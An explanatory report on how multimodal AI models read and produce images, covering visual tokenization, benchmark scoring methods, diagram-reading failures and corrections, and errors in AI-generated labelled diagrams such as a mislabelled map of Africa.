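# Physical and spatial reasoning limits in multimodal AI models

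## How multimodal models take in images, and how they are tested

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, most often text with images or video. The most common type is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs, operate computer screens and answer questions about charts. Physical and spatial reasoning includes following the lines of a diagram, telling where objects are relative to one another, working out how a place looks from another position, and judging what will fall, fit or collide.

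A model can give expert-level answers to text questions and still fail visual questions that most adults find easy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to the score table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 522 questions about ordinary photographs and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The model answered 53.6% correctly, the best result among 25 models, while people answered 93.1% correctly. These scores cannot isolate visual ability as the cause of the gap, because the tests also differ in subject and format. GPQA contains no images and offers four answers to choose from.

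### From pixels to an answer

Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a good example because its developers have published the design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a projector (which the team calls a merger) and a language model.

Software first divides the image into a grid of small squares, called patches. The vision encoder, a neural network with roughly 400 million parameters in the larger Qwen3-VL models, turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder combines information across patches, so each patch's list also reflects its surroundings. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) explains that most VLMs start from an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions. That training makes the numbers for an image more similar to those for its own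 caption and less similar to those for other captions.

The projector then converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can use. In Qwen3-VL it is a two-layer network that turns each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, the unit in which the language model receives image information. The Qwen team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. They then trained all the parts together on about a trillion tokens. Qwen3-VL also sends features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, which adds detail without adding tokens.

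In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models, visual tokens enter the language model's context alongside the tokens for words, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Because the visual tokens arrive in one sequence, row by row, the model needs a record of where in the image each one came from. Alam and colleagues note that many VLMs give each token a single position number, while the Qwen models encode vertical and horizontal position separately.

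The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. Recent models usually write a chain of thought first, a text in which they work towards the answer. The 25 models that Guo and colleagues tested averaged around 4,000 chain-of-thought tokens per question. The visual tokens stay available as the model writes, but the basic pipeline does not return to the pixels. A detail that the encoder dropped therefore stays lost unless other software lets the model crop the image and send the enlarged piece through the encoder again.

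### How fine the grid is

Splitting an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into patches 16 pixels wide gives 1,024 / 16 = 64 patches per side, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 in all. Merging each two-by-two block of patches into one token leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 visual tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. For an image of height *H* and width *W*, *VTCBench* (2025) gives the Qwen3-VL token count as *H* × *W* / (16 × 16 × 4).

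So each token represents a 32-by-32 square, or 1,024 pixels. A line two pixels wide that runs straight across the square covers 64 of them, about 6%. In a circuit diagram, a dot covering even fewer pixels may show whether two wires join or cross.

Resizing an image can thin its lines before it reaches the encoder. Shrinking a drawing from 4,096 pixels across to 1,024 reduces a four-pixel line to one pixel. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 2,500 patches of 32 by 32 pixels at the "high" detail setting, so an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels shrinks to 1,600 by 1,600. The "original" setting does not shrink an image of that size. Astra uses full size by default, while the older GPT-5.4 defaults to "high". If a test report omits the setting, readers cannot be sure what resolution the model worked from.

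Designs also differ between developers. The table compares four models on an 896-by-896-pixel image, using the formulas in *VTCBench* for the Qwen models, the description of Gemma 3 (an open model from Google) in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), and OpenAI's counting rule for Astra. OpenAI's rule is meant for billing and does not show how Astra's encoder works internally.

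| Model | Image area per token (pixels) | Tokens for the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28 × 28 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 × 32 | 784 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 × 32 | 784, before a billing multiplier of 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 |

Other VLMs first cut a large image into tiles, often 448 pixels wide, and encode each tile separately into about 256 tokens. Patches in different tiles cannot exchange information inside the encoder (*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, 2025). A line that crosses the edge of a tile therefore reaches the language model in two pieces.

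A coarse grid does not prove that detail is lost. A visual token is typically a list of several thousand numbers and can hold much more than the average colour of its square. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, measured what extra tokens buy. They ran 26 open models on images resized to between 224 pixels and 8K, and fitted the share of wrong answers *L* with the formula

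$$L(N,R) = e_{\infty} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the language model and *R* the number of visual tokens. *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants, and $e_{\infty}$ is the error that would remain if both *N* and *R* grew without limit. The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in the measured errors. Many questions became easier with more tokens or a larger language model. But for 30.7% of the pairs of question and model series, accuracy averaged below 20% across all the sizes tried. For these pairs, the probability of the correct option was only 0.014 higher in the largest quarter of configurations than in the smallest quarter. Resolution is thus one of several causes of error, at least in these models, which have up to 72 billion parameters.

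### Reading, drawing and acting

Models that generate images work in the opposite direction, turning text, sometimes with a picture to edit, into pixels. They commonly start from random noise and remove it in steps, or produce image tokens one after another. A single chat product may combine a model that reads images with one that generates them. In OpenAI's API, when GPT-6 Astra is asked for a picture, it calls a separate GPT Image model to draw it. If the picture has a label on the wrong part, the product's name does not show whether the fault lies in Astra's instructions or in how the image model followed them.

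Reading a diagram and producing a labelled one are two of five abilities that are easily confused because all are called "spatial". Reading a diagram means recovering the information it records, such as which two components a dashed line connects in a wiring plan. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle when solid, dashed and dotted lines mean different things. Producing a labelled diagram requires putting each label on the correct part. A model that draws a heart can fail to put "left ventricle" on the left ventricle even if it can describe the anatomy correctly.

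To relate objects across viewpoints, a model must work out how a scene looks from somewhere other than the camera's position. Guo and colleagues use a photograph of a diver and a black fish above some coral to ask whether the diver can see the fish. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, although the diver is swimming away from it. To predict a physical outcome, a model must also work out how the scene will change over time. When asked whether the "T" in a shop sign would hit a stop sign if it fell straight down, Astra again answered yes because the two line up in the photograph, but they are well apart in the street.

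Acting in an environment means choosing a step, observing its result and choosing again. ARC-AGI-3 tests this in abstract form with unfamiliar turn-based puzzles whose goals the player has to discover, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. A robot clearing a table goes through the same loop, but also needs sight, touch and motor control.

Alam and colleagues divide spatial reasoning more broadly, into static reasoning about fixed arrangements and dynamic reasoning about changing ones. The division is useful, but real questions often involve both. The question about the falling "T" is nominally about motion, but the motion is trivial, and Astra's error was in judging depth in a still picture.

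### How a test is scored

Chance level is the average score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. To compare tests with different numbers of options, one can rescale a score *s* by its chance level *c* as (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For example, a model that answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly and guesses randomly on the rest would score 62.5% on average, which rescales to 0.5.

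Multiple choice also helps a model that does not know the answer but can rule out the implausible options. Free answers remove that help but need grading. Testers commonly write a rubric, a list of points that a correct answer must contain, and have another language model check each answer against it. Guo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, as the grader and counted an answer as correct only if it met every point. Because a grader might favour its own output, they regraded five models with graders from two other companies. The ranking stayed the same, and Claude Opus 5 had given itself no advantage. Regrading cannot catch a mistake in the reference answer, because the graders were instructed to treat it as true and did not receive the image.

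Small score differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. On a test of 522 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, with a 95% interval of 4.1 points either way. Two other models scored 46.6% and 44.6% on the same test, which is too close to rank them.

A human baseline is the score people get on the same test, and it depends on who took the test and what they had to do. The 93.1% comes from twenty annotators who wrote free answers, as the models did. Reviewers had already removed every question they could not agree on, along with many that needed no inference, and kept 522 of 3,466 drafts. This filtering raises the human score, but it also makes the test less ambiguous for the models, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points.

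In a blind control, testers ask the question without the image. If the score hardly drops, the wording alone revealed the answer. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% without images, and most of the questions it got right had two possible answers. However, testers had told the model in the blind run to admit when it lacked information and not to guess, and it would probably have scored higher if told to guess every time.

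The exact-text control replaces the image with a correct written description. A model that fails only with the picture has trouble reading the image, while one that also fails with the description has trouble reasoning about the contents. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites work on synthetic spatial tasks in which text-only models outperformed VLMs that received the same information as an image. This suggests that the VLMs had trouble reading the image in those tasks. The control works best where words can capture everything relevant, as with a circuit or a grid. Guo and colleagues argue that their own questions cannot be adequately translated into text. In the falling "T" example, a description that gave the depth of both signs would already contain the judgement being tested.

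Two other settings can change the same model's score. One is reasoning effort, which controls how long a chain of thought the model may write. Raising it does not always improve the score. On questions about what had happened before a photograph, GPT-6 Astra's score dropped 14 points when Guo and colleagues raised the effort from "high" to the next level. The model had one attempt at each of 50 such questions, so the drop amounts to seven answers and may be partly noise.

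The harness is the software around the model, which supplies its tools and memory and controls how it receives input. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Without that harness it scored 62.7%, the figure in R&D World's headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Harnesses also affect scores on questions about photographs. On a subset of 388 questions from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model work in many steps. It took a median of 72 steps per question.

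## Reading diagrams

Reading a diagram takes two steps. A model must first identify the marks on the page and how they connect, such as which stations each line on a transit map joins. It must then use this information to answer the question, for example by finding the route with the fewest changes. If a test scores only the final answer, a wrong answer may come from either step.

A square with corners A, B, C and D is enough to show the problem. Its edges are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. A spanning tree is a set of edges that links all the points without forming a loop. Any three of the four edges do this, so the square has four spanning trees. A simple path leads from one point to another without visiting any point twice. Two simple paths lead from A to C, one through B and one through D.

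Suppose a model answers that the square has one spanning tree. It may have overlooked the edge A–B. In that case it misread the drawing but counted correctly, because the three remaining edges form exactly one spanning tree. Or it may have identified all four edges and stopped counting trees too early.

A model can also misread a diagram and still answer correctly. If it overlooks A–B and imagines a diagonal from A to C, it will still find two simple paths between those corners: the diagonal itself and the route through D. On the spanning-tree question, the same misreading would produce a wrong answer, three. To tell the two steps apart reliably, testers need a transcription, a written record of the connections the model saw, which they can score separately from the answer.

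### Tasks that young children can do

Some tasks require little beyond reading the image. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 of them, modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. They include spotting the odd one out among similar patterns, following tangled lines, counting stacked blocks and continuing a pattern. The researchers discarded images that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two reviewers agreed on the answer.

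Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, completed the whole set and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the tasks to 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above that level but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives the charted scores as roughly 40% for three-year-olds, 45% for Gemini, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Each of the 20 tasks is worth five points, so Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds is one task. The children also all came from one school. The comparison with adults, who answered all 388 questions, is much more reliable.

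Line tracing is one of the two groups of tasks that bear most directly on diagrams. In one example, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the other two items because it changed lines at a crossing. The answer to such a question only transcribes which ends are connected, so an error in it is a reading error.

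Scores on line tracing varied widely. On "Lines Observation", where the model must follow curves through intersections, Gemini scored 83.3%, GPT-5.2 55.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 0%, while adults scored 100%. On "Connect the Lines", GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% and Gemini 13.2%, against 89.5% for adults. These subsets are too small to establish which model traces lines better. The published percentages for "Lines Observation" fit a set of only nine questions.

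Block counting was hard for every model. Gemini scored highest, at 20.5%, while adults scored 100%. Because some blocks in the pile are hidden from view, a wrong total could come from misjudging where a block ends, forgetting the hidden blocks or adding incorrectly, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models turn shapes into words before reasoning about them, and so lose contours and crossings that words cannot capture. In one failed puzzle, Gemini compared the candidate pieces in words, describing a "shoulder" on one and a narrow "neck" on another, and then chose the wrong piece. This fits their explanation, but the failure would look much the same if the vision encoder had lost the contour before the language model received any input. BabyVision has no control to distinguish the two.

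Newer models have replaced those in the January paper, and scores have risen sharply. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8-27B scores 65.7% on BabyVision, or 85.6% "with CI". "CI" most likely stands for code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The same card gives 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, an older model of the same size. Qwen released the older model on 22 April 2026 and the newer one on 14 August, so the score without tools more than doubled in under four months.

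The gain is more likely to come from training than from size, since Chen and colleagues had measured 22.2% for a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many. Training may have improved the models' vision in general, or it may have prepared them for this kind of puzzle. Chen and colleagues published the test questions and built another 1,400 by the same method to study the effect of training. The developer reported the new scores itself.

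Models with high general ability can still score poorly on these tasks. In Qwen's own comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 beats Qwen3.8-27B on graduate-level science questions, 91.3% to 89.2%, but scores only 12.6% on BabyVision. Even the best of these results, 85.6% with tools, is 8.5 points below the adults' score. Without tools, the gap is 28.4 points.

### Two questions about one drawing

Doubts about how well models read simple figures go back at least to the 2024 paper *Vision language models are blind*. Its tasks included counting the rows and columns of a grid and the single-coloured paths between two subway stations, and models of that time often failed. A wrong count could come from misreading the figure or from miscounting. Liu (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Seeing vs. Counting*.

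Liu, who works at Google, asked models to count the spanning trees in each drawing and, separately, the simple paths between opposite corners. Many of the drawings were grids of numbered points with some of the connecting lines left out, and the smaller grids ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 points. Because both questions used the same drawing, a difference in accuracy between them cannot come from one picture being more cluttered than the other.

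Mathematically the questions differ a great deal. One can count spanning trees without listing them, by calculating a determinant, a single number obtained from a table of the connections. For the square, the table has one row and one column for each point. The diagonal holds the number of edges at each point, and −1 marks each pair of points that share an edge. After deleting the row and column of any one point, one gets

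$$\det\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}=2(4-1)-2=4$$

which agrees with the count by hand. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so it stays manageable for large drawings. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for counting simple paths in general. The problem belongs to a class that theorists call #P-complete, and they expect that no such method exists.

Counting simple paths is harder in theory than counting spanning trees, but the answer is often smaller. On one grid of 4 × 5 points, Liu counted 200 simple paths between the corners and 324,268 spanning trees. Comparing models' performance on the two questions therefore shows whether they struggle with a problem's theoretical difficulty or just with big numbers.

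Liu added two checks. In the transcription check, the model had to list all the connections before giving its answer, and Liu scored the list and the answer separately. If the list was correct but the answer was wrong, the error was in the counting. In the exact-text control, the model received the correct list of connections instead of the image.

The main model was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low thinking setting. It answered 392 questions using chain of thought, without running code, and got 144 wrong. In 115 of those (80%), its transcription was perfect. The other 29 errors came with a faulty transcription, but the model also failed those questions in the exact-text control, so misreading may not have caused them. Liu then took one transcription per image, independent of the question, and sorted the errors by cause on a larger set of 921 questions. The model had read 378 of 384 images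 exactly. Counting alone accounted for 389 errors, reading alone for one, and both together for 23.

The counting failed mostly because the answers were large. Each tenfold increase in the correct answer divided the model's odds of getting it right by 2.38, so a thousandfold increase divided them by about 13. Theoretical difficulty mattered far less. The model got 38% of the spanning-tree counts and 39% of the path counts right, even though the fast method works only for spanning trees.

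The pattern suggests that the models count by listing cases, which takes longer as the answer grows. They know the relevant mathematics. Accuracy on most tasks barely changed when Liu named the theorem in the prompt, and models that wrote programs used determinants unprompted. But they rarely completed such a calculation in chain of thought. All 288 attempts to count the spanning trees of a 6 × 6 grid failed, across all configurations. Using ten times as many tokens in the chain of thought raised the answer size at which accuracy fell to 50% by roughly a factor of a thousand.

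This result depends on the model. Gemma 4 31B, run without a chain of thought, misread the drawings much more often. On the determinant and #P-complete questions, it got both the transcription and the answer wrong about 42% of the time, and transcribed the drawing exactly but answered wrong about 40% of the time. Misreading also limited the scores of the Qwen3-VL models.

### When code does the counting

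In another condition, the model wrote a Python program containing the connections it had identified, and a computer ran it. Gemini 3.8 Flash then answered 93% of the 392 questions correctly, up from 63% with chain of thought. Code had removed most of the counting errors, so Liu moved on to larger drawings, with grids of 7 × 7 to 10 × 10 points and answers of up to 38 digits.

On 60 questions about 24 such grids, the model solved none using chain of thought. It solved 57 by writing programs from the exact list of connections, but only 6 by writing them directly from the image. Since the model could write the right program when given the connections, nearly all of the gap between 57 and 6 comes from errors in reading the image.

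The model missed only 44 of the 2,777 lines in the large grids (1.6%). But a single missing line changes the number of spanning trees (in the square, from four to one), and the model transcribed just 13 of the 24 grids without an error.

Of the lines the model missed, 38 were horizontal and only 6 were vertical. When Liu rotated the image by 90 degrees, the model tended to miss the lines that had become horizontal, so its weakness depended on a line's direction in the image. This also explains why asking again about the same image helps little. In a later test, two readings of the upright image missed the same 113 lines, while an upright reading and a reading of a copy rotated by 90 degrees shared only 7 misses.

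Liu used this to correct transcription errors. The model lists the connections in the upright image, then in a rotated copy. Software keeps every connection that appears in both lists. When a connection appears in only one, the model receives a small crop showing just the two points and decides whether a line joins them. In the first run, this happened about nine times per grid, and the model decided all 207 cases correctly. A program then computes the answer from the checked list. No step uses the correct answer.

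The table shows how many drawings Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed exactly. The rendered diagrams in the last column are grids and other graphs that Liu drew in the style of real documents.

| Method | First 24 grids | 96 new grids | 48 rendered diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upright view | 13 | – | 13 |
| Enlarged crops of the whole image | 1 or 7, depending on the crops | – | 18 |
| Upright view read twice | 15 | 57 | – |
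| Upright view plus copy turned 90°, with crop checks | 22 (21 when repeated) | 86 | 35 |
| Upright view plus copy turned 180°, with crop checks | – | 86 | 37 |

On the 96 new grids, the rotated second view raised the number of exact transcriptions from 57 to 86. Liu had registered this test in advance, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The rerun on the first 24 grids gave 21 exact transcriptions with the rotated view and 15 with a repeated upright view, a difference that chance could produce with so few grids.

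Rotating the page 180 degrees worked as well as a quarter turn, even though it leaves horizontal lines horizontal, so the benefit does not depend on changing the lines' orientation. The improvement comes from a second reading whose errors differ from those of the first, followed by a close-up crop wherever the two disagree. On the plain grids, cropping the entire image from the start gave worse results than a single full view. The method cannot recover a line that both readings miss, because it crops only the places where they disagree.

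### Drawings in technical styles

Working documents are much messier than plain grids, so Liu drew 88 graphs in four other styles: the copper traces of a printed circuit board, a blueprint floor plan, a transit map, and a slanted view of a desk with cast shadows. The model transcribed 13 of the 48 large graphs exactly from a single view, about 27%. Adding a copy rotated by 90 or 180 degrees raised the count to 35 or 37. The model again missed horizontal lines more often than vertical ones, by a factor of 4.7.

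Four of the eight criteria that Liu registered before running this test were not met, including the expectation that the quarter turn would do better than the half turn. The second reading still improved the transcriptions in styles that the method had not been developed on.

These drawings are easier than real schematics in that Liu checked only whether the model recovered the list of connections used to generate each one. An engineer reading a circuit diagram also needs the component symbols, their values and the meaning of different line styles, and an architect needs dimensions and notes. A model that fails to recover the connections in 35 of 48 generated drawings from one view would probably do no better on scanned originals.

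### Turning diagrams into working programs

*MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tests a task closer to professional use. Each of its 780 problems is to find the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest way to move goods through a network. The text gives the goal and the rules, while network diagrams, maps, schedules or tables supply the data. The model must write the problem as a set of equations and then as a program for a solver, software that finds the optimum. Li and colleagues ran each program and compared the result with the verified answer.

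The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 52.1% of problems on the first attempt, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 51.3%. The average across six general-purpose models was 29.9%. GPT-5.4's code ran without crashing in 91.8% of attempts, so in about two fifths of its attempts the program ran but gave the wrong result.

Average accuracy fell from 43.4% on easy problems to 15.9% on hard ones. That drop cannot show which step failed, because the hard problems can have both denser pictures and more complicated mathematics. Liu criticises earlier benchmarks for mixing these two kinds of difficulty.

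To look for the cause, Li and colleagues examined 3,302 failures from one typical run. In a separate request, they asked each model to extract the data from the same text and images without solving the problem, then compared the result with the true data. The extracted data were wrong in 62.1% of cases and right in 32.7%, and the other 5.2% of responses were unusable. For GPT-5.4, the extracted data were wrong in 82.0% of failures.

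A wrong extraction does not prove that misreading caused the failure. When Li and colleagues also supplied all the data in the pictures as correct text, the share of solved problems rose from 29.4% to 51.7%. That gain of 22.3 percentage points is only about half the share of attempts that failed with a wrong extraction, which was about 44% (62.1% of the 70.6% that failed). Many of the other attempts with wrong extractions would apparently have failed anyway, because the model also set up the wrong equations or wrote faulty code.

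Li and colleagues ran the extraction check only on failures, so it is unknown how often the models would also have made extraction errors on problems they solved. The check was also a new request, so a model may have misread something that it had read correctly the first time. The control with correct data is stronger evidence, and it shows large losses at both steps.

### Why the fault appears in different places

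Liu found that 80% of errors followed a perfect reading when models counted in chain of thought. Li and colleagues found wrong data behind most failures in MM-OptBench, where a solver does the calculation. Liu's tests with code are a closer match to MM-OptBench, and their results agree better with it. On the large grids, Liu examined 28 wrong programs from a prompt that made the model choose its counting method first. All 28 contained a wrong set of connections, and 22 counted that set correctly.

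Diagrams also differ in how much a model must read. A 6 × 6 grid has at most 60 possible lines, each present or absent. An optimization problem may require dozens of costs, capacities and times, each with its exact value and its place in the network. If a model read each item with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would read 60 items correctly 55% of the time, but 300 items only 5% of the time. Real errors cluster, as they did in Liu's grids, so the true decline is slower, but longer inputs still create more chances for an error that makes the answer wrong.

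BabyVision is at the other extreme, since many of its pictures are hard to put into text. A list of connections contains everything that matters in a grid, so a model that has transcribed the grid no longer needs the picture, but no short list can capture the exact outline of a puzzle piece. One model can therefore transcribe small grids almost perfectly while a similar model scores low on BabyVision.

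The share of a model's failures that involve misreading depends on how often it fails for other reasons. Suppose two models each misread 20 out of 100 diagrams. If the first also makes programming errors on 20 other diagrams, misreading accounts for half of its failures. If the second makes programming errors on only 5 others, misreading accounts for 80% of its failures, although both models read equally well. In MM-OptBench, wrong extractions made up 82.0% of GPT-5.4's failures, the largest share of any model tested, but GPT-5.4 also had the highest score, so this share doesn't show that it reads worse than the other models.

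## Producing labelled diagrams

An AI product can make a labelled bicycle diagram by adding labels to an existing picture, generating a new picture that includes the labels, or writing a program that draws the bicycle and its labels. These methods fail in different ways, so a failure with one is weak evidence about the others.

To label an existing picture, a model must first find the right part, which is a diagram-reading task. *AnnoBench* (2026), a benchmark for adding notes to charts, includes a request to write country names beside particular points on a scatter plot. A model may pick the wrong point or write the wrong name. Even if it gets both right, it may print the name on top of something else.

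An image generator produces a diagram's drawing and lettering together, as pixels. *CAGE* (2026) tested three open generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 400 prompts for educational diagrams. On average, fewer than 19% of the labels exactly matched the requested text, and in chemistry only 8.2% did. The same pictures scored 4.1 out of 5 for appearance. Current commercial generators spell much better than these older models.

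When a model writes a program to draw a diagram, the program places each word at stated coordinates and draws the letters from a font. The model can still get a coordinate or a name wrong. The pipeline in *DisciplineGen-1M* (2026) therefore renders the code as an image and has a model inspect it for errors, such as a label attached to the wrong element. If the image fails, a model receives it with the criticism and rewrites the code.

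Diagrams made with an image generator can be more faithful than diagrams drawn in code. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude's code-drawn diagrams an average of 43.7 for faithfulness, compared with 53.1 for diagrams from a system that combined Claude with GPT Image 2, OpenAI's image generator. The image-based diagrams were less concise (30.0 against 45.7) and, unlike the code-drawn ones, had no editable source. When an image generator polished the code-drawn diagrams, it tended to change their meaning by turning one-way arrows into two-way arrows.

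### How a correct word ends up on the wrong part

A label is right only if the word is legible and correctly spelt, and the word or the line leading from it points to the thing it names. Spelling depends on one small patch of the image, but pointing to the right thing depends on how that patch relates to another, which may be on the far side of the picture and connected only by a thin line.

Image generators learn largely from pictures paired with captions, and captions rarely describe which part each label is attached to. The caption "a labelled diagram of a bicycle" fits a picture equally well whether the line from "rear brake" ends at the brake or at a gear. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about physics in *Towards Physics-Faithful Generation of Scientific Diagrams*. Web captions for physics diagrams are often as short as "a diagram of a pendulum" and leave out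 the forces and their directions. A generator trained on them can learn what such diagrams look like without learning the rules behind them.

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues retrained BAGEL, an open model, on physics diagrams with detailed notes on the objects, forces and laws in each, without changing its architecture. Accuracy on yes/no questions about details of the generated diagrams rose from 46.4% to 75.7%. Those questions came from the same kind of notes as the training data, which favours the retrained model. But its partial-credit score on GenExam, an outside benchmark, also rose from 13.8% to 54.8%. Missing information in captions is therefore probably a large part of the problem, at least for this model.

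### The same prompts from 2022 to 2025

In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis each published a set of drawing prompts that image generators got wrong. Marcus's September set included a ladder and a bicycle with labelled parts. Davis's October set included a rabbit with four ears. They later repeated 17 of these prompts. In an article with Davis, Marcus (2024) reported that DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's generator, had got only one of the 17 partly right in the first round.

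The second round took place in November 2024 with ChatGPT-4o. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024) gives the full exchanges. ChatGPT usually had three attempts at each picture, and Davis explained the fault after each wrong one. Davis ran the prompts again in July 2025 and published the results under the same title (Davis, 2025). The table shows seven of them.

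| Request | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, with a label on a part you stand on | Failed | Correct |
| Bicycle, with labels on the parts that roll on the ground | Failed | Correct |
| Rabbit with four ears | Failed | Correct |
| Violin with strings but no bridge | Failed | Correct |
| White bicycle with no wheels | Failed | Failed: the chain was wrong |
| Airplane with eagle's wings | Failed | Failed: it had both kinds of wings |
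| Coffee cup with many holes | Failed | Failed: the cup held coffee despite the holes |

Marcus and his co-author counted 13 failures among the 17 prompts for November 2024. Davis later counted 11, and several of the verdicts were close calls. In July 2025 only four of the 17 failed. The fourth failure was a bicycle with orange pedals, which was missing its second pedal. Davis then asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned, and ChatGPT failed that too.

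Image generators commonly have trouble leaving something out on request, such as a violin's bridge. According to the instructions in *PaperBanana-Interact* (2026), a system for revising scientific diagrams, naming an unwanted element often causes the generator to draw it, so the prompt should describe what should be there instead.

The improvement between the two reruns is clear, but Davis judged the pictures himself and held only one conversation per prompt. By July 2025 most of the prompts had also been public for almost three years. The bicycle prompt is also a lenient test, because both wheels roll on the ground and swapping their labels would hardly count against a generator.

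### Mislabelled pictures since then

In Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), the linguist Mark Liberman collected examples of GPT-5 putting labels on the wrong parts of simple drawings. The writer Gary Smith had asked for a possum with five labelled body parts. The animal looked reasonable, but four of the five labels were wrong. The line from "nose" led to a leg and the line from "tail" to a foot. Liberman asked for a cat and a human hand with four labels each, and again got good drawings with badly placed labels.

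A reader of Language Log pointed out that the words around the possum were in sensible places but the lines pointed to the wrong places. Liberman also uploaded a picture and asked GPT-5 to label it. He thought the result was acceptable, though another reader objected that the label for a hand pointed to an empty spot.

In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* (2026), Marcus examined a labelled bicycle from a newer OpenAI generator. At first glance it looked better than his earlier examples, but the rear brake was labelled "seat stay" (a tube of the frame) and the large rear gear was labelled "rear brake". A label for a spoke pointed to blank space. Many modern bicycles have a disc brake near the rear gear, but this drawing showed an older type of brake, mounted higher up. Marcus concluded that the generator had combined the label position from one design with the drawing of another.

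He then asked for a taller-than-average tandem with a rack and panniers, which he thought he would not easily find online. In the resulting diagram, the rear derailleur, which shifts the chain between gears, was inside the back wheel. One of the handlebars was shaped like a saddle, and the part labelled "rear brake" belonged to the luggage rack.

### The State Department's map of Africa

In July 2026 the US State Department showed a map of Africa with every named country in the wrong place. The map appeared in a talk by Jeff Graham, the top US health envoy, at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro. Nigeria was landlocked in the Sahara, Mozambique was in the Horn of Africa, and Ivory Coast was on the wrong side of the continent. Reuters reported the error in *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (30 July 2026), which The Spokesman-Review and CNA carried.

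Reuters found a watermark in the image indicating that it came from OpenAI tools. OpenAI said it was investigating. The State Department took "full responsibility" and said a team member had hastily changed the slides before the event.

The coloured areas on the map do not match any national borders. In the comments on Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), a reader suggested that the areas are drainage basins, because white patches inside them match Lake Victoria, Lake Turkana and Lake Malawi. Liberman replied that the OpenAI program had apparently chosen this base map itself. If so, no placement of the labels could have made the map correct. Another reader noticed that Ivory Coast was in the right place judging by its colour, and that only its line pointed elsewhere.

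The Reuters report does not identify the model, the prompt or the source of the base map. It is also unknown whether the team member uploaded a map, or whether anyone edited or checked the image afterwards. The watermark links the image to OpenAI's tools but cannot show which step introduced the errors. The case is better evidence of poor checking than of how any particular model performs.

### Measuring how often labels go wrong

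People tend to share the most absurd pictures, so such examples cannot show how often generators fail. Two benchmarks from June 2026 try to measure this. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) introduces the larger one, FEPBench, which contains 1,300 natural-science illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals. Experts wrote a prompt for each illustration, and nine generators produced images from these prompts in April 2026.

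GPT-5.4 first broke each original illustration into small elements: objects, labels, relations such as arrows, and layout. Experts then corrected the lists. Each label that the prompt called for receives the score

$$m = E \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}A\right)$$

Here *E* is 1 if the label's text is exactly right, *R* is 1 if the label is readable, and *A* is 1 if the label is attached to the intended object or region; otherwise each is 0. A correctly spelt, readable label on the wrong part therefore scores 0.5, and a misspelt label scores 0 even on the right part. Arrows and other relations that appear in the picture get half their score for the right type and half for the right direction.

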